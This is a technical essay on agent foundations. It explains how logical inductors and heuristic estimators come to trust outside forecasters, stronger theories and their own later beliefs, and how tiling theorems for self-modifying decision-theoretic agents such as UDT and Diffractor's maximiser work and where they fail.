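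The overconfident expert, whose 0.9 meant 80% and whose 0.1 meant 20%, shows how demanding the condition is. On the days when the expert says 0.9, its average error is 0.1. A test that selects those days detects the error, so the theorem doesn't apply to the expert's own forecasts. But an efficient program can also compute the corrected forecast 0.125 + 0.75F, where F is the expert's forecast. If the corrected forecasts pass every admissible test, the inductor's prices approach 0.8 and 0.2, so the inductor recalibrates the expert's forecasts instead of copying them.

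The same goes for information that the outsider lacks. If some other efficient program gives useful evidence about φₙ, a test can select days by that program's output and expose the outsider's error. The inductor is guaranteed to match an outsider's forecasts only when no efficient rule can improve on them. This resembles Reflection, but it concerns how often sentences are true, not what the inductor expects. In a one-sided version, if the truth values average at least as high as the forecasts on every admissible test, the inductor's price ends up no lower than the forecast, apart from a vanishing error. This covers an underconfident forecaster who says 70% when 80% of the sentences are true.

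Calling this deference slightly overstates it. The theorem would hold even if nobody had announced the forecasts, since the inductor might find the same pattern unaided. The inductor also does not need any opinion about the outsider's accuracy. The outsider is more capable only in a limited sense, because it must run in polynomial time, but it may still know a method that the inductor will take a very long time to discover.

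### Disagreement when answers come back

If an inductor learns the answer to each question before it faces the next, its prices become right on average, even if the truths don't look random. Garrabrant and his co-authors extend this result from single sentences to bundles of shares whose total value the theory settles. For example, a bundle might hold one share for each digit in a block of 1,000, where each share pays out if its digit is a seven.

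Suppose the test counts only questions on which the outsider's forecast is more than 0.1 above the inductor's price. If there are infinitely many such questions and the answers keep arriving in time, the inductor's prices will be right on average over those questions, so the outsider's forecasts must be too high by at least 0.1 on average. For example, if the outsider keeps forecasting 0.7 while the inductor's price is 0.5, the answer is yes about half the time.

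With good feedback, an inductor still can't indefinitely disagree in one direction with an efficiently computable forecaster that is right on average whenever they disagree. Suppose the inductor always assigns 0.5, while the forecaster assigns 0.9 or 0.1 and is right on average in each case. Both are perfectly calibrated over all the questions together. But a test can select the questions to which the forecaster assigns 0.9. The inductor's prices on those are too low by 0.4 on average, so it would have to raise them.

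### Forecasters too slow to run

If the inductor doesn't have time to compute an outsider's forecast, neither result applies directly, because no admissible test can depend on that forecast. In that case, the inductor's response should depend on why the outsider is reliable.

Sometimes the theory can prove the outsider right, one case at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two slow programs, *helper* and *prg*, where *prg* outputs 0 on every input for which *helper* returns an error. Running both programs on an input would prove this for that input, but could take longer than the age of the universe. The inductor still learns, by day n, to give "*prg* outputs 0 on input n" at least as high a probability as "*helper* returns an error on input n", without needing a general proof covering every input. Similarly, if a slow forecaster's estimate F(X) always lies within 0.01 of the true value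 of X, the inductor's estimate of X comes to lie within about 0.01 of its estimate of F(X).

A forecaster with only a good statistical record is a harder case, because the theory can't prove that its individual forecasts are right. Suppose the forecast for φₙ will be ready by some later day g(n), when φₙ is still unsettled. The earlier results then combine into a three-step argument.

1. By day g(n), the inductor can compute the forecast. If the truths then look random around the forecasts to every test available at that stage, the inductor's price for φₙ approaches F(φₙ).
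2. On that day, the inductor therefore values the difference between a share of φₙ and F(φₙ) at about zero.
3. Since traders can resell to the inductor on day g(n), it must already value the difference at about zero on day n.

So today's price approaches today's estimate of what the outsider will say:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[F(φₙ)].

The inductor trusts the outsider because its later self will have seen the outsider's forecasts and will have reason to agree with them. The assumption in step 1 is stronger than it looks, because the forecasts must also pass tests that can use all the computing time available by day g(n), and those tests may find patterns that nobody could find on day n.

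If no computable schedule limits how long the forecasts take, a suitable day g(n) may not exist. An oracle that can determine whether any program halts is an extreme example. The argument also fails for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable, since there is no truth value for the outsider to get right. These theorems give the inductor no reason to defer in either case, even if the outsider is wiser.

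### Believing in a stronger theory

One reasoner can be more capable than another because it uses a stronger mathematical theory. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics, proves many things that Peano arithmetic cannot. An agent that relies on proof can approve only successors weaker than itself, so an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't approve one that reasons in ZFC.

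A logical inductor can go further. Let T be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that the inductor's price on day n for the following sentence approaches 1:

T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols.

This follows from the inductor's ability to recognise a pattern of theorems before it has their proofs. If T is consistent, each of these sentences is true and can be confirmed by checking every proof of the given length, so even Peano arithmetic can prove it. The sentences are also easy to write, because a program that computes f(n) can stand in for the number itself.

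But the inductor never becomes certain that T has no contradiction of any length unless its own theory proves this, because in the limit it gives a probability below 1 to every sentence its theory can't prove. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic thus becomes nearly certain that ZFC is consistent up to length f(n), for each f, but permanently doubts the general claim to some degree. This doubt is reasonable because Peano arithmetic can't rule out nonstandard models in which a contradiction exists but has a length greater than every ordinary number.

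Consistency is also weaker than truth, since a consistent theory can include the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. But when a finite computation can settle a claim, a consistent T that includes basic arithmetic proves the claim only if it is true. Suppose T proves that a program outputs 7 when it really outputs 3. T can also prove that the program outputs 3, by following the program's steps, so T is inconsistent. The inductor's own theory can prove any claim of this kind that a consistent T proves.

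If an efficient program lists ZFC's theorems about the outputs of particular programs, an inductor based on Peano arithmetic will learn to believe them as they appear, assuming ZFC is consistent. It may do so even when the only proofs in Peano arithmetic are extremely long. This trust doesn't extend to ZFC's theorems about questions that no finite computation can settle, and the inductor may remain uncertain about those theorems forever.

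### Trusting one's own limit

Each sentence's price converges, so a logical inductor has a set of limiting beliefs, which we can write as P∞. These beliefs obey the laws of probability, are certain of every theorem and give zero probability to everything the theory refutes. No algorithm can compute them, but for a bounded reasoner they are about the best possible adviser that still resembles itself. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether some logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic (PA) meets two conditions for every sentence φ:

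- PA proves that the limit P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- Eₙ[P∞(φ)] ≈ Pₙ(φ).

The second condition is the averaging condition with P∞ as the expert. It doesn't follow from the theorems about later days, because they require a program that computes which later day to use, and the limit doesn't correspond to any day.

The obvious construction meets the first condition but not the second. It adds a clause to the standard algorithm that sets every price to 0 forever if PA ever turns out to be inconsistent. The clause never takes effect, because PA is consistent. But it lets PA prove that the limits exist, since prices converge if PA is consistent and become 0 if it isn't. PA also proves that the *limiting* price of a trivially true sentence is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The inductor's estimate of that limiting price therefore approaches the inductor's probability that PA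 is consistent, even though the sentence's price approaches 1. If that probability is 0.9, the inductor will price the sentence at nearly 1 but estimate its limiting price at about 0.9.

Garrabrant suggested starting from an inductor that accepts a sentence only if it doesn't contradict the ones it has already accepted. A commenter tried a similar construction in which, if PA turns out to be inconsistent, the deductive process continues by adding the alphabetically first sentence that is compatible with those already accepted. PA can then prove that the inductor has sensible limits whether or not PA is consistent. The commenter still needed to show that the inductor becomes confident that today's price is close to the limit. The argument assumed that PA proves this for all but finitely many days, but the commenter later marked that step as false and said the construction seemed to be broken.

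PA can prove that prices eventually settle, but it cannot prove of any particular day that they have settled by then. It cannot rule out that a contradiction will turn up after that day and change the prices.

The same commenter also argued that supposing PA is consistent does not change the price the inductor expects for φ on any computable later day f(n). For a fixed φ, this follows from the convergence of prices. The prices on day n and day f(n) eventually differ by less than any given margin, and a finite computation can confirm this for each n, so the inductor learns to expect it whether or not it supposes that PA is consistent. No finite computation can compare today's price with the limit, so doubts about PA's consistency matter only for what the inductor expects of the limit.

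### Why the limiting beliefs are not a logical inductor

A market that posted the limiting prices from the first day and never changed them would be exactly right about every provable or refutable sentence, but a simple trader could exploit it. On day n, the trader buys n shares of a refutable sentence whose refutation won't appear until long after day n. The shares are free because the sentence's limiting price is 0. But the proofs published so far leave open the possibility that the sentence is true, in which case the shares would be worth n.

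The trader's net worth can never fall below zero, and its possible value on day n grows without limit. This meets the definition of exploitation, even though the trader never receives a payout. A real logical inductor prevents this by keeping the prices of such shares above zero until the refutation arrives. The prices shrink, but the trader's total cost grows without limit if it keeps buying more and more shares.

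The logical induction criterion judges prices by what the published proofs leave open, so a correct answer given too early counts as unjustified confidence. If the criterion valued shares only in worlds consistent with every theorem, published or not, this trader's shares would be worthless and it would gain nothing. An adviser can therefore be right about every question that has an answer and still fail the criterion that underlies a logical inductor's trust in itself. This means a bounded reasoner can't justify deferring to P∞ by treating it as a further stage of the same process.

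### When the better reasoner has considered more arguments

A logical inductor gives influence to methods that have done well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a reasoner that relies on arguments instead of a track record. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, G(Y | Π). An argument might be a proof, a partial calculation, or a reason to treat two quantities as unrelated. Like a proof checker, G uses only the arguments it is given, but it also accepts inconclusive ones.

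The hoped-for application involves an outsider that is too slow to run. Suppose a slow neural network is trustworthy and a fast one behaves like it on the training data. G would estimate the slow network's output on a new input without running it, using arguments that explain why the two networks agree and a record of the fast network's calculations on that input. If the reasons for agreement no longer held, the estimate could differ from the fast network's output, which would be a sign that the output was unreliable. Nobody yet has a suitable G, so the open question is what conditions it should meet.

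Here the more capable reasoner is the same algorithm with more arguments. If Π contains Π′, then G with Π′ plays the role of E, and G with Π plays the role of F. Christiano and colleagues start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120, and each argument proves the value of one digit.

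| Digits that G has seen proved | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| All twenty | 78 |

Their first condition, iterated estimation, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π.

This is the averaging condition again. After seeing the digit of √101, G should expect its next estimate to be 90.5, because the digit of √102 is 4.5 on average. The digit is actually 4, so the estimate will fall to 90, but G cannot foresee that without using the argument.

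Their stronger condition, error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both part of Π.

Given the arguments Π₂, G should expect no correlation between the error in one estimate and any other estimate that uses no arguments beyond those used in the first. Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose Π₂ is empty. If Π and Π₁ both contain the argument about √101, the remaining error in Y comes from the other nineteen digits. Knowing X doesn't help predict those digits, so the expected product of that error and the estimate of X is 0.

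Removing the argument from Π but leaving it in Π₁ breaks the rule. The estimate of Y is then 90, and its error tends to be positive when X is high. The expected product of this error and X is the variance of a random digit, 8.25. Adding X − 4.5 to 90 would improve the estimate, giving 90.5 when X is 5. A reasoner's errors should be unpredictable from what it has considered, but may well be predictable from other information. For the same reason, Bob should not have copied Ann when he had seen a coin toss that she had not.

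Error orthogonality resembles the weighted theorem for logical inductors, with an estimate in place of the weight. One could derive trust above a threshold from it by letting X be a soft threshold applied to G(Y | Π) and setting Π₁ equal to Π, but only if G, given Π, evaluates that threshold correctly. The basic conditions on G don't ensure this, since they don't even require G to estimate 2 × 2 as 4 unless an argument shows it.

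### Why the conditions do not yet pick out an estimator

G might satisfy iterated estimation by a trick, checking whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, returning G(Y | Π′). It would then appear to trust its better-informed self, but only because that rule was hard-coded. Christiano and colleagues want the condition to follow from how G reasons in general. They leave open whether other requirements, such as never contradicting a proof, would rule the trick out. The conditions are also awkward to use in a search for G, because even the simplest case involves an estimate about G's own code.

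They therefore tried replacing G's opinion of its errors with the actual average error over some range of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f) × X is zero, which means that adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce f's average squared error. For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b has the right average and its errors are unrelated to its own value, but it isn't accurate with respect to a, because its error is 2a. If one can compute how strongly the available estimates are correlated, linear regression combines them into one that is accurate with respect to them all.

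Two test problems showed the difficulty. One was to estimate the average product of n random variables with a joint normal distribution. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, which gives 3 terms for four variables and 654,729,075 for twenty. Each partial estimate adds up some of these terms, and merging two estimates by regression requires counting the terms they share. Christiano and his co-authors prove that computing this count is as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Random sampling gives a good approximation in many cases, but it can take exponentially long when two estimates are nearly identical. They conjecture that no efficient method gives an exact merge.

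The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiplies the chosen entries together and adds up the products. Three simple estimates use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Combining them by regression is accurate for randomly filled tables, but sometimes gives a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. This happens, for example, with a table of odd size that is all zeros except for a single 1. A more natural method multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate. It never gives a negative answer for a table without negative entries, but it isn't accurate on average.

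The choice of test problems is a deeper weakness. G is meant to give a sensible estimate of one expression in light of certain arguments, and that expression does not determine which others to average it with. Christiano and his co-authors conclude that average accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original conditions. They still think a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have no formal version of this that satisfies them.

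Another problem with treating the reasoner who has considered more arguments as the better one is that someone may have chosen the arguments to mislead. In the square-root example, suppose a person works out all twenty digits and then shows G valid proofs of only the four that are 8 or 9, those of √104, √110, √114 and √116. G's estimate rises from 90 to 34 + 16 × 4.5 = 106, while the true sum is 78.

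Iterated estimation doesn't prevent this because it concerns a set of arguments named in advance. Before seeing these four digits, G should expect them to leave its estimate at 90 on average. The problem arises when the arguments are chosen after looking at the answers. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether G should detect such selection itself or whether a separate measure should rate the quality of the arguments. One proposal penalizes an argument for every computation it contains, which favours short explanations over long lists of results. They expect this to help in searching for good arguments, but it would not stop bad ones from misleading G.

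## Does trust in predictions extend to trust in decisions?

Trust in F's predictions extends to its decisions if the agent totally trusts F on every quantity, F has exactly the same goals as the agent, and F's estimates don't affect outcomes. Under these conditions, and with finitely many possible worlds, the equivalence theorem of Dorst and colleagues implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by letting F choose as by choosing for itself. If an adviser's goals differ from the agent's, or its estimates affect outcomes, it can predict perfectly and still choose badly for the agent.

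### An accurate adviser with other aims

A patient thinks it 30% likely that she needs an operation. A surgeon will examine her and learn for certain whether she does, so she can totally trust his estimates on that question. But he cares only about the fee he earns for operating.

| | Operation needed (0.3) | Operation not needed (0.7) | Patient's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's payoff if he operates | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
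| Patient's payoff if they wait | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Surgeon's payoff if he operates | 1 | 1 | |
| Surgeon's payoff if they wait | 0 | 0 | |

If the surgeon shared her aims, he would operate exactly when she needed it, and she would get 10 either way. But he will always operate, which she values at 4.4, and she values waiting at 7. She should therefore keep the decision and wait, even though he knows more than she does. She trusts his estimates of her payoff, but he decides based on his estimates of his own payoff.

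She could ask for his estimates and make the decision herself, which would again be worth 10, but only if he reports what he found. If he knows she will follow his report, he gains by always telling her that she needs the operation. His report then carries no information, and her best choice is to wait. Total Trust concerns the estimates an adviser holds, which may differ from the ones it reports.

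The surgeon's aims needn't match hers exactly. Suppose he cares about her payoff as much as she does, and also values a fee at c. When she doesn't need the operation, he will perform it only if 2 + c is more than 10, so a fee worth less than 8 never changes his choice. More generally, such an adviser never gives up more than c of the agent's estimated payoff on a single decision, because the fee could not make up for a larger loss. The surgeon's examination is worth 3 to her, the difference between 10 and 7, so if c is below 3, she can hand over the decision without working out when the fee would sway him.

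### When the estimate changes the outcome

Suppose a respected forecaster announces whether a bank will fail. If the forecaster predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the forecaster predicts survival, the bank survives. Either announcement will turn out to be right, so a shareholder can safely believe whichever one she hears. But if the bank would survive without an announcement and the forecaster might predict failure, she would rather the forecaster said nothing.

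A decision can also affect outcomes because somebody predicts it. Demski and colleagues discuss a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

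0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that decides by its updated beliefs will refuse.

After seeing heads, the agent has learned a true fact and forgotten nothing. It wants money as much as it did before, and it correctly predicts that it will get nothing in return for paying. Yet before the toss, the agent has reason to bind its later self to pay. The equivalence theorem doesn't apply because it gives each option a fixed payoff in each world, and here the payoff on tails depends on whether the agent would pay if the coin landed heads.

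Philosophers disagree about whether refusing is a mistake. Demski's 2026 essay *coherent care* mostly defends paying, but allows for an agent that cares only about the world it is actually in. How the coin landed is then part of what the agent cares about, and its earlier and later stages can in effect have different aims. Demski hasn't fully worked out this view. If it is right, an agent that refuses is more like the patient's surgeon than a poor reasoner.

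### Actions that nobody takes

To make a decision, an agent needs to estimate what will happen if it takes each available action, but it can usually check only the estimate for the action it takes. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons every day. Button A pays 0.5 and button B pays 0.9, but the agent starts out believing that B pays 0.2. It presses A every day, so it learns exactly what A pays and nothing about B. Its later self will also estimate B at 0.2, so the averaging condition holds. The agent therefore sees nothing wrong with its later estimates, even though its estimate of B is never corrected.

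A logical inductor's market may not correct this mistake. A bet on what B would pay if pressed is called off on any day the agent presses A, so no trader can profit from the mistake. In *coherent care*, Demski describes the same problem for learning agents in general. An agent has little evidence about actions it rarely takes, so an unlucky starting belief can make it wrongly fear that one of them would be catastrophic. It then avoids that action and doesn't get the experience that would correct the belief.

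The agent could explore by occasionally pressing B. In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor points out that the useful theorems about logical inductors apply to an action only if the sum of its probabilities over time grows without limit. If the agent presses B with probability 1/n on day n, it will press B about 14 times in the first million days and will never stop. With probability 1/n², it will press B an average of only 1.6 times in total, which may not be enough to learn from.

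Diffractor also warns that without exploration an agent's conditional estimates can become nonsensical or self-fulfilling, as in the cosmic ray problem. An agent that never explores may believe that it would press B only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent does badly at everything. It then expects disaster conditional on pressing B, so it avoids B and never tests the belief. This estimate might be correct, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if an undamaged agent decided to press B.

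### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Because accurate predictions are not enough, Demski and colleagues define trust directly in terms of decisions. They divide an agent's life into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it would not prefer to modify the trustee given the opportunity. Whether the trustor trusts the trustee therefore depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties *tiles* if the earlier stages of an agent with those properties trust the later stages, even when the available modifications could remove the properties.

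A desirable property generally can't tile by itself. For example, if an agent stays honest only because it values its reputation, its concern for reputation has to persist too. A proof of tiling must therefore cover every property it relies on.

Unlike Total Trust, this kind of trust doesn't require the trustor to expect the trustee's estimates to be accurate, as long as no available modification looks better. It also adds the requirement that the trustor be content with what the trustee will do, including any effects of other people predicting it. The agent with the two buttons trusts its later self in this sense, even though neither the earlier nor the later self knows what button B pays.

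Diffractor set out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep doing so. Each day the agent chooses an action and a program that will make the next day's choice. The question is whether it will ever prefer a successor that does not maximise expected utility. The argument has four assumptions:

- **Abstract and concrete estimates agree.** If the agent will in fact take action 4, its estimate for "the action I take" equals its estimate for action 4.
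- **The environment is fair.** Learning that the agent itself will choose a certain action is not bad news about how well that action will turn out.
- **The agent can copy.** The next day's maximiser can compute what any rival program would do next and do the same.
- **Conditional future-trust holds.** Given the agent's choice, today's estimate of the utility equals today's estimate of tomorrow's estimate.

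The first assumption rules out causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it would cause. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it picks the side of a penny that a near-perfect predictor has not picked. A causal agent may expect 0.5 each from heads and tails, because it is unsure what the predictor picked, but 0 from "whichever side I pick". Evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action, gives 0 in all three cases.

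To explain the need for copying, Diffractor describes an environment that rewards agents for doing the hamster dance. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program can do them correctly, so the agent expects more reward from "do whatever that program does" than from any specific movement. If the agent can compute the program's next movement, it can copy it and remain a maximiser, but otherwise it has a reason to hand over control permanently.

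Given these assumptions, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some rival successor to a maximiser. Tomorrow's maximiser could copy the rival's next choice, so its own choice will be at least as good as the rival's by tomorrow's estimates. Conditional future-trust implies that the same holds by today's estimates, so the agent cannot strictly prefer the rival.

### When conditional future-trust holds

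Let φ be a claim about what the agent chooses. In the notation used so far, conditional future-trust is

E[F(X) | φ] = E[X | φ].

Diffractor calls this "emphatically false in general", and the agent counting sevens shows why. Let φ be the claim that the full count is 130. Given φ, the agent estimates the count at 130. But it also expects about 78 of those sevens to be in the first 600 digits, so it expects tomorrow's estimate to be 78 + 40 = 118. The two sides differ because tomorrow's self won't know whether φ is true. If φ is instead the claim that the first 600 digits contain 72 sevens, tomorrow's self will know whether it is true, and both sides are 112.

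Diffractor therefore required the later self to give φ probability 1 exactly when φ is true, and thought it plausible that logical inductors meet this condition in the limit. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory cannot prove, and proposed using E[F(X | φ)] = E[X | φ] instead. Diffractor replied that the claim covered only sentences that get settled, such as what the agent did, and that the replacement would fail because the proof brings in the later self's estimate only after supposing φ. The commenter answered that φ must then be settled by the day in question, not just eventually. Diffractor agreed, but by the end was less confident about extending the property to every condition.

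The commenter seems to be right about the timing. The weighted self-trust theorem for logical inductors also supports part of Diffractor's claim. If one uses the later price of φ as the weight, the theorem gives

E[X × w] ≈ E[F(X) × w].

If the inductor will have settled φ by then, w is close to 1 when φ is true and close to 0 when it is false. Dividing by the probability of φ gives conditional future-trust in the limit, provided this probability doesn't tend to zero. The property is therefore least certain to hold for actions the agent hardly ever takes.

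Exploration would keep those probabilities up, but it breaks the proof, because an exploring successor sometimes deliberately takes an action that does not look best. Diffractor calls this "a weird tension" and leaves it unresolved. The proof also needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor's estimates only approach. Diffractor was also unsure how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox, in which an agent should press a button eventually but gains by waiting. The button never gets pressed if each day's agent trusts the next day's agent to press it.

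### Updateless decision theory

Evidential agents like Diffractor's may still want to modify themselves before a problem like counterfactual mugging. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays Omega the $10. Let E now be the agent's expectation operator before any observations, and U its utility. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, responds to each observation o with the action a that maximises

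E[U | I respond to o with a].

UDT 1.1 instead chooses a complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when an agent must coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine asking an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice and telling it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it assigns probability q to the other press being green, it expects $10q from green and $5(1 − q) from red, so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3.

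UDT 1.1 has a very short tiling theorem. It assumes Policy Fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. This rules out, for example, punishing an agent for being written in C++. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that doesn't but leads to the same outward behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one.

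Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation and never has to trust itself at another decision point. A realistic agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance. The theorem doesn't allow for an unpredictable trustee, so it doesn't satisfy the Vingean Principle.

UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, so it is a better candidate. But it would want to turn itself into UDT 1.1 whenever it might fall into the red-button trap. A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this condition, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. By Policy Fairness, the plain counterpart of the agent's policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. By Policy Coordination,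 the counterpart's action must then look at least as good as any self-modification the agent would choose. Demski and colleagues criticise their own result because it nearly assumes that the agent believes its decisions are good, which is what they wanted to explain.

### The third theorem, step by step

Their third theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose a robot makes one choice on Monday and another on Tuesday. On Monday it can pretend to solder its circuits or charge its battery, and on Tuesday it can turn left or right. It can also really solder its circuits, which will force a particular turn on Tuesday. V(a, b) is the robot's expected utility given that it does a on Monday and b on Tuesday. (The days and numbers are added here. The theorem itself concerns any two observations.)

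| Monday | Left on Tuesday | Right on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend to solder | 7 | 4 |
| Charge battery | 8 | 5 |

The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Really soldering, so as to force a turn, is worth the same as pretending to solder and then making that turn anyway.
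- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the robot knows only that on Tuesday it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair. With a suitable action on Monday, it must expect at least as much utility as the best pair gives. ("Argmax" is the mathematical name for the option that maximises something.)
- **Action Coordination.** The robot is certain that the Tuesday action that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
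- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The robot is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that is.

Suppose the robot considers soldering its circuits to force a right turn.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth V(pretend, right) = 4.
2. That is no more than the best the robot could do on Monday if it were going to turn right anyway, which is V(charge, right) = 5.
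3. That in turn is no more than the value of the best pair, V(charge, left) = 8.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, there is a plain Monday action, here charging, from which the robot expects at least 8 if on Tuesday it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair.
5. By Action Coordination, it can replace "whichever action belongs to the best pair" with "whichever action looks best on its own" without changing the estimate.
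6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is already certain that it will take the action that looks best on its own. Supposing so adds nothing, and charging is worth at least 8 without any supposition about Tuesday.

So soldering is worth 4 and charging is worth at least 8. The same steps show that the robot never strictly prefers any self-modification the assumptions allow. It reaches this conclusion without predicting its turn on Tuesday, as the Vingean Principle requires.

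### Knowing how good the next move will be

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose the robot knows that on Tuesday it will take whichever action looks best, but thinks that action is equally likely to be left or right. It then values charging at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. Soldering to force a left turn is worth 7, so the robot will solder. This doubt would be unreasonable with only two options, because the robot could compare their values, but with a million options it might not have time to find the largest.

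Faith in Joint Argmax excludes all such doubt. The robot need not know which action will be best, but it must either know how much utility that action will bring or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". In an appendix, they prove a variant that applies the same faith to one choice at a time, but it requires a stronger coordination assumption, namely that learning one action never changes the best choice elsewhere.

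A trust condition on expectations could replace this assumption in one important case. Suppose each Tuesday action b has a payoff U_b that does not depend on who chooses it or on what anyone predicts. Let F be the robot's estimates on Tuesday, after it has learned more, and suppose it will take the action with the highest F(U_b). If conditional future-trust holds given each possible choice, then on Monday

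E[payoff of Tuesday's choice] = E[max F(U_b)] ≥ max E[F(U_b)] = max E[U_b],

where each maximum runs over the actions b. The first equality uses conditional future-trust for each choice and adds up the results. The inequality holds because taking the best option in each case is at least as good as taking one fixed option in every case. The last equality is the averaging condition.

For example, suppose the robot charges its battery on Monday, when it estimates the value of turning left at 8 and right at 5. By Tuesday its estimates will be either 10 and 3 or 6 and 7, with equal probability. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, while committing to left is worth 8. The robot doesn't need to know which way it will turn or how much it will gain, so this argument fits the Vingean Principle better than Faith in Joint Argmax does.

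For a logical inductor, one can use the weighted theorem without dividing by the probability of each choice, so rarely chosen actions cause little trouble. The weights must be continuous, so the choice would have to shift gradually between nearly tied options, but this loses little value because the options are almost equally good.

Even with the replacement, the theorem does not hold for UDT. A UDT agent evaluates both days' actions by the same initial expectations, so it has no better-informed F to trust. The argument also fails for problems like counterfactual mugging, where payoffs depend on predictions of the choice. Moreover, the argument shows only that the robot expects its later choice to be good. If nobody ever turns right, F(U_right) may stay wrong, and the robot will accept a later self that keeps making the same mistake.

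### Updateless agents that are still thinking

The theorems also require an agent to have estimated its own estimates without running out of time. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction instead, but logical induction fits awkwardly with UDT. Self-trust is valuable because a logical inductor's later beliefs are better than its early ones. Its early prices can be almost anything, but UDT tells the agent to act on its early beliefs.

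Demski and colleagues would like an agent to act as if it had updated on the results of further thinking whenever that is advantageous. They illustrate this with another version of counterfactual mugging, in which the coin may be biased and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses, which correspond to the results of further thinking. If on tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads, and pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, or h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and treat the coin as fair.

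It isn't obvious what such an agent "observes" when it merely thinks for longer. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, treats tomorrow's complete list of prices as the observation. The sentence that states this list is too long for the inductor to have priced today, so Eisenstat assigns probabilities to the possible lists so that today's price for each shorter sentence is the average of its possible prices tomorrow. This is the same averaging condition as before, and it is still too weak, because being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's satisfies it. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would allow a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

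### Replies and later work

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that cites work from September 2025, tries to weaken the assumption directly. If the robot underestimates the value of its best later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. This bound is easy to check because the proof uses the assumption only once and every later step is an equality.

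The manuscript then claims that a learning agent's average error tends to zero. The agent tests hypotheses that each recommend a pair of actions and predict a reward, and it stops relying on those that predict more reward than it receives. One version of the claim requires that the agent's two choices be probabilistically independent and that one action be best whatever the agent does elsewhere. Another version drops these requirements if the agent commits to trying every pair infinitely often, while exploring a shrinking fraction of the time.

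Even if the proofs are right, an average is a weak guarantee here. An agent could strongly prefer to modify itself on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is only 20 of the first million days, and the average would still tend to zero. But a single modification could remove the properties that were supposed to persist. The manuscript also keeps the assumption of Limited Self-Modification. Demski and colleagues expect to weaken that assumption but not to remove all limits for learning agents, because no agent can observe the full consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

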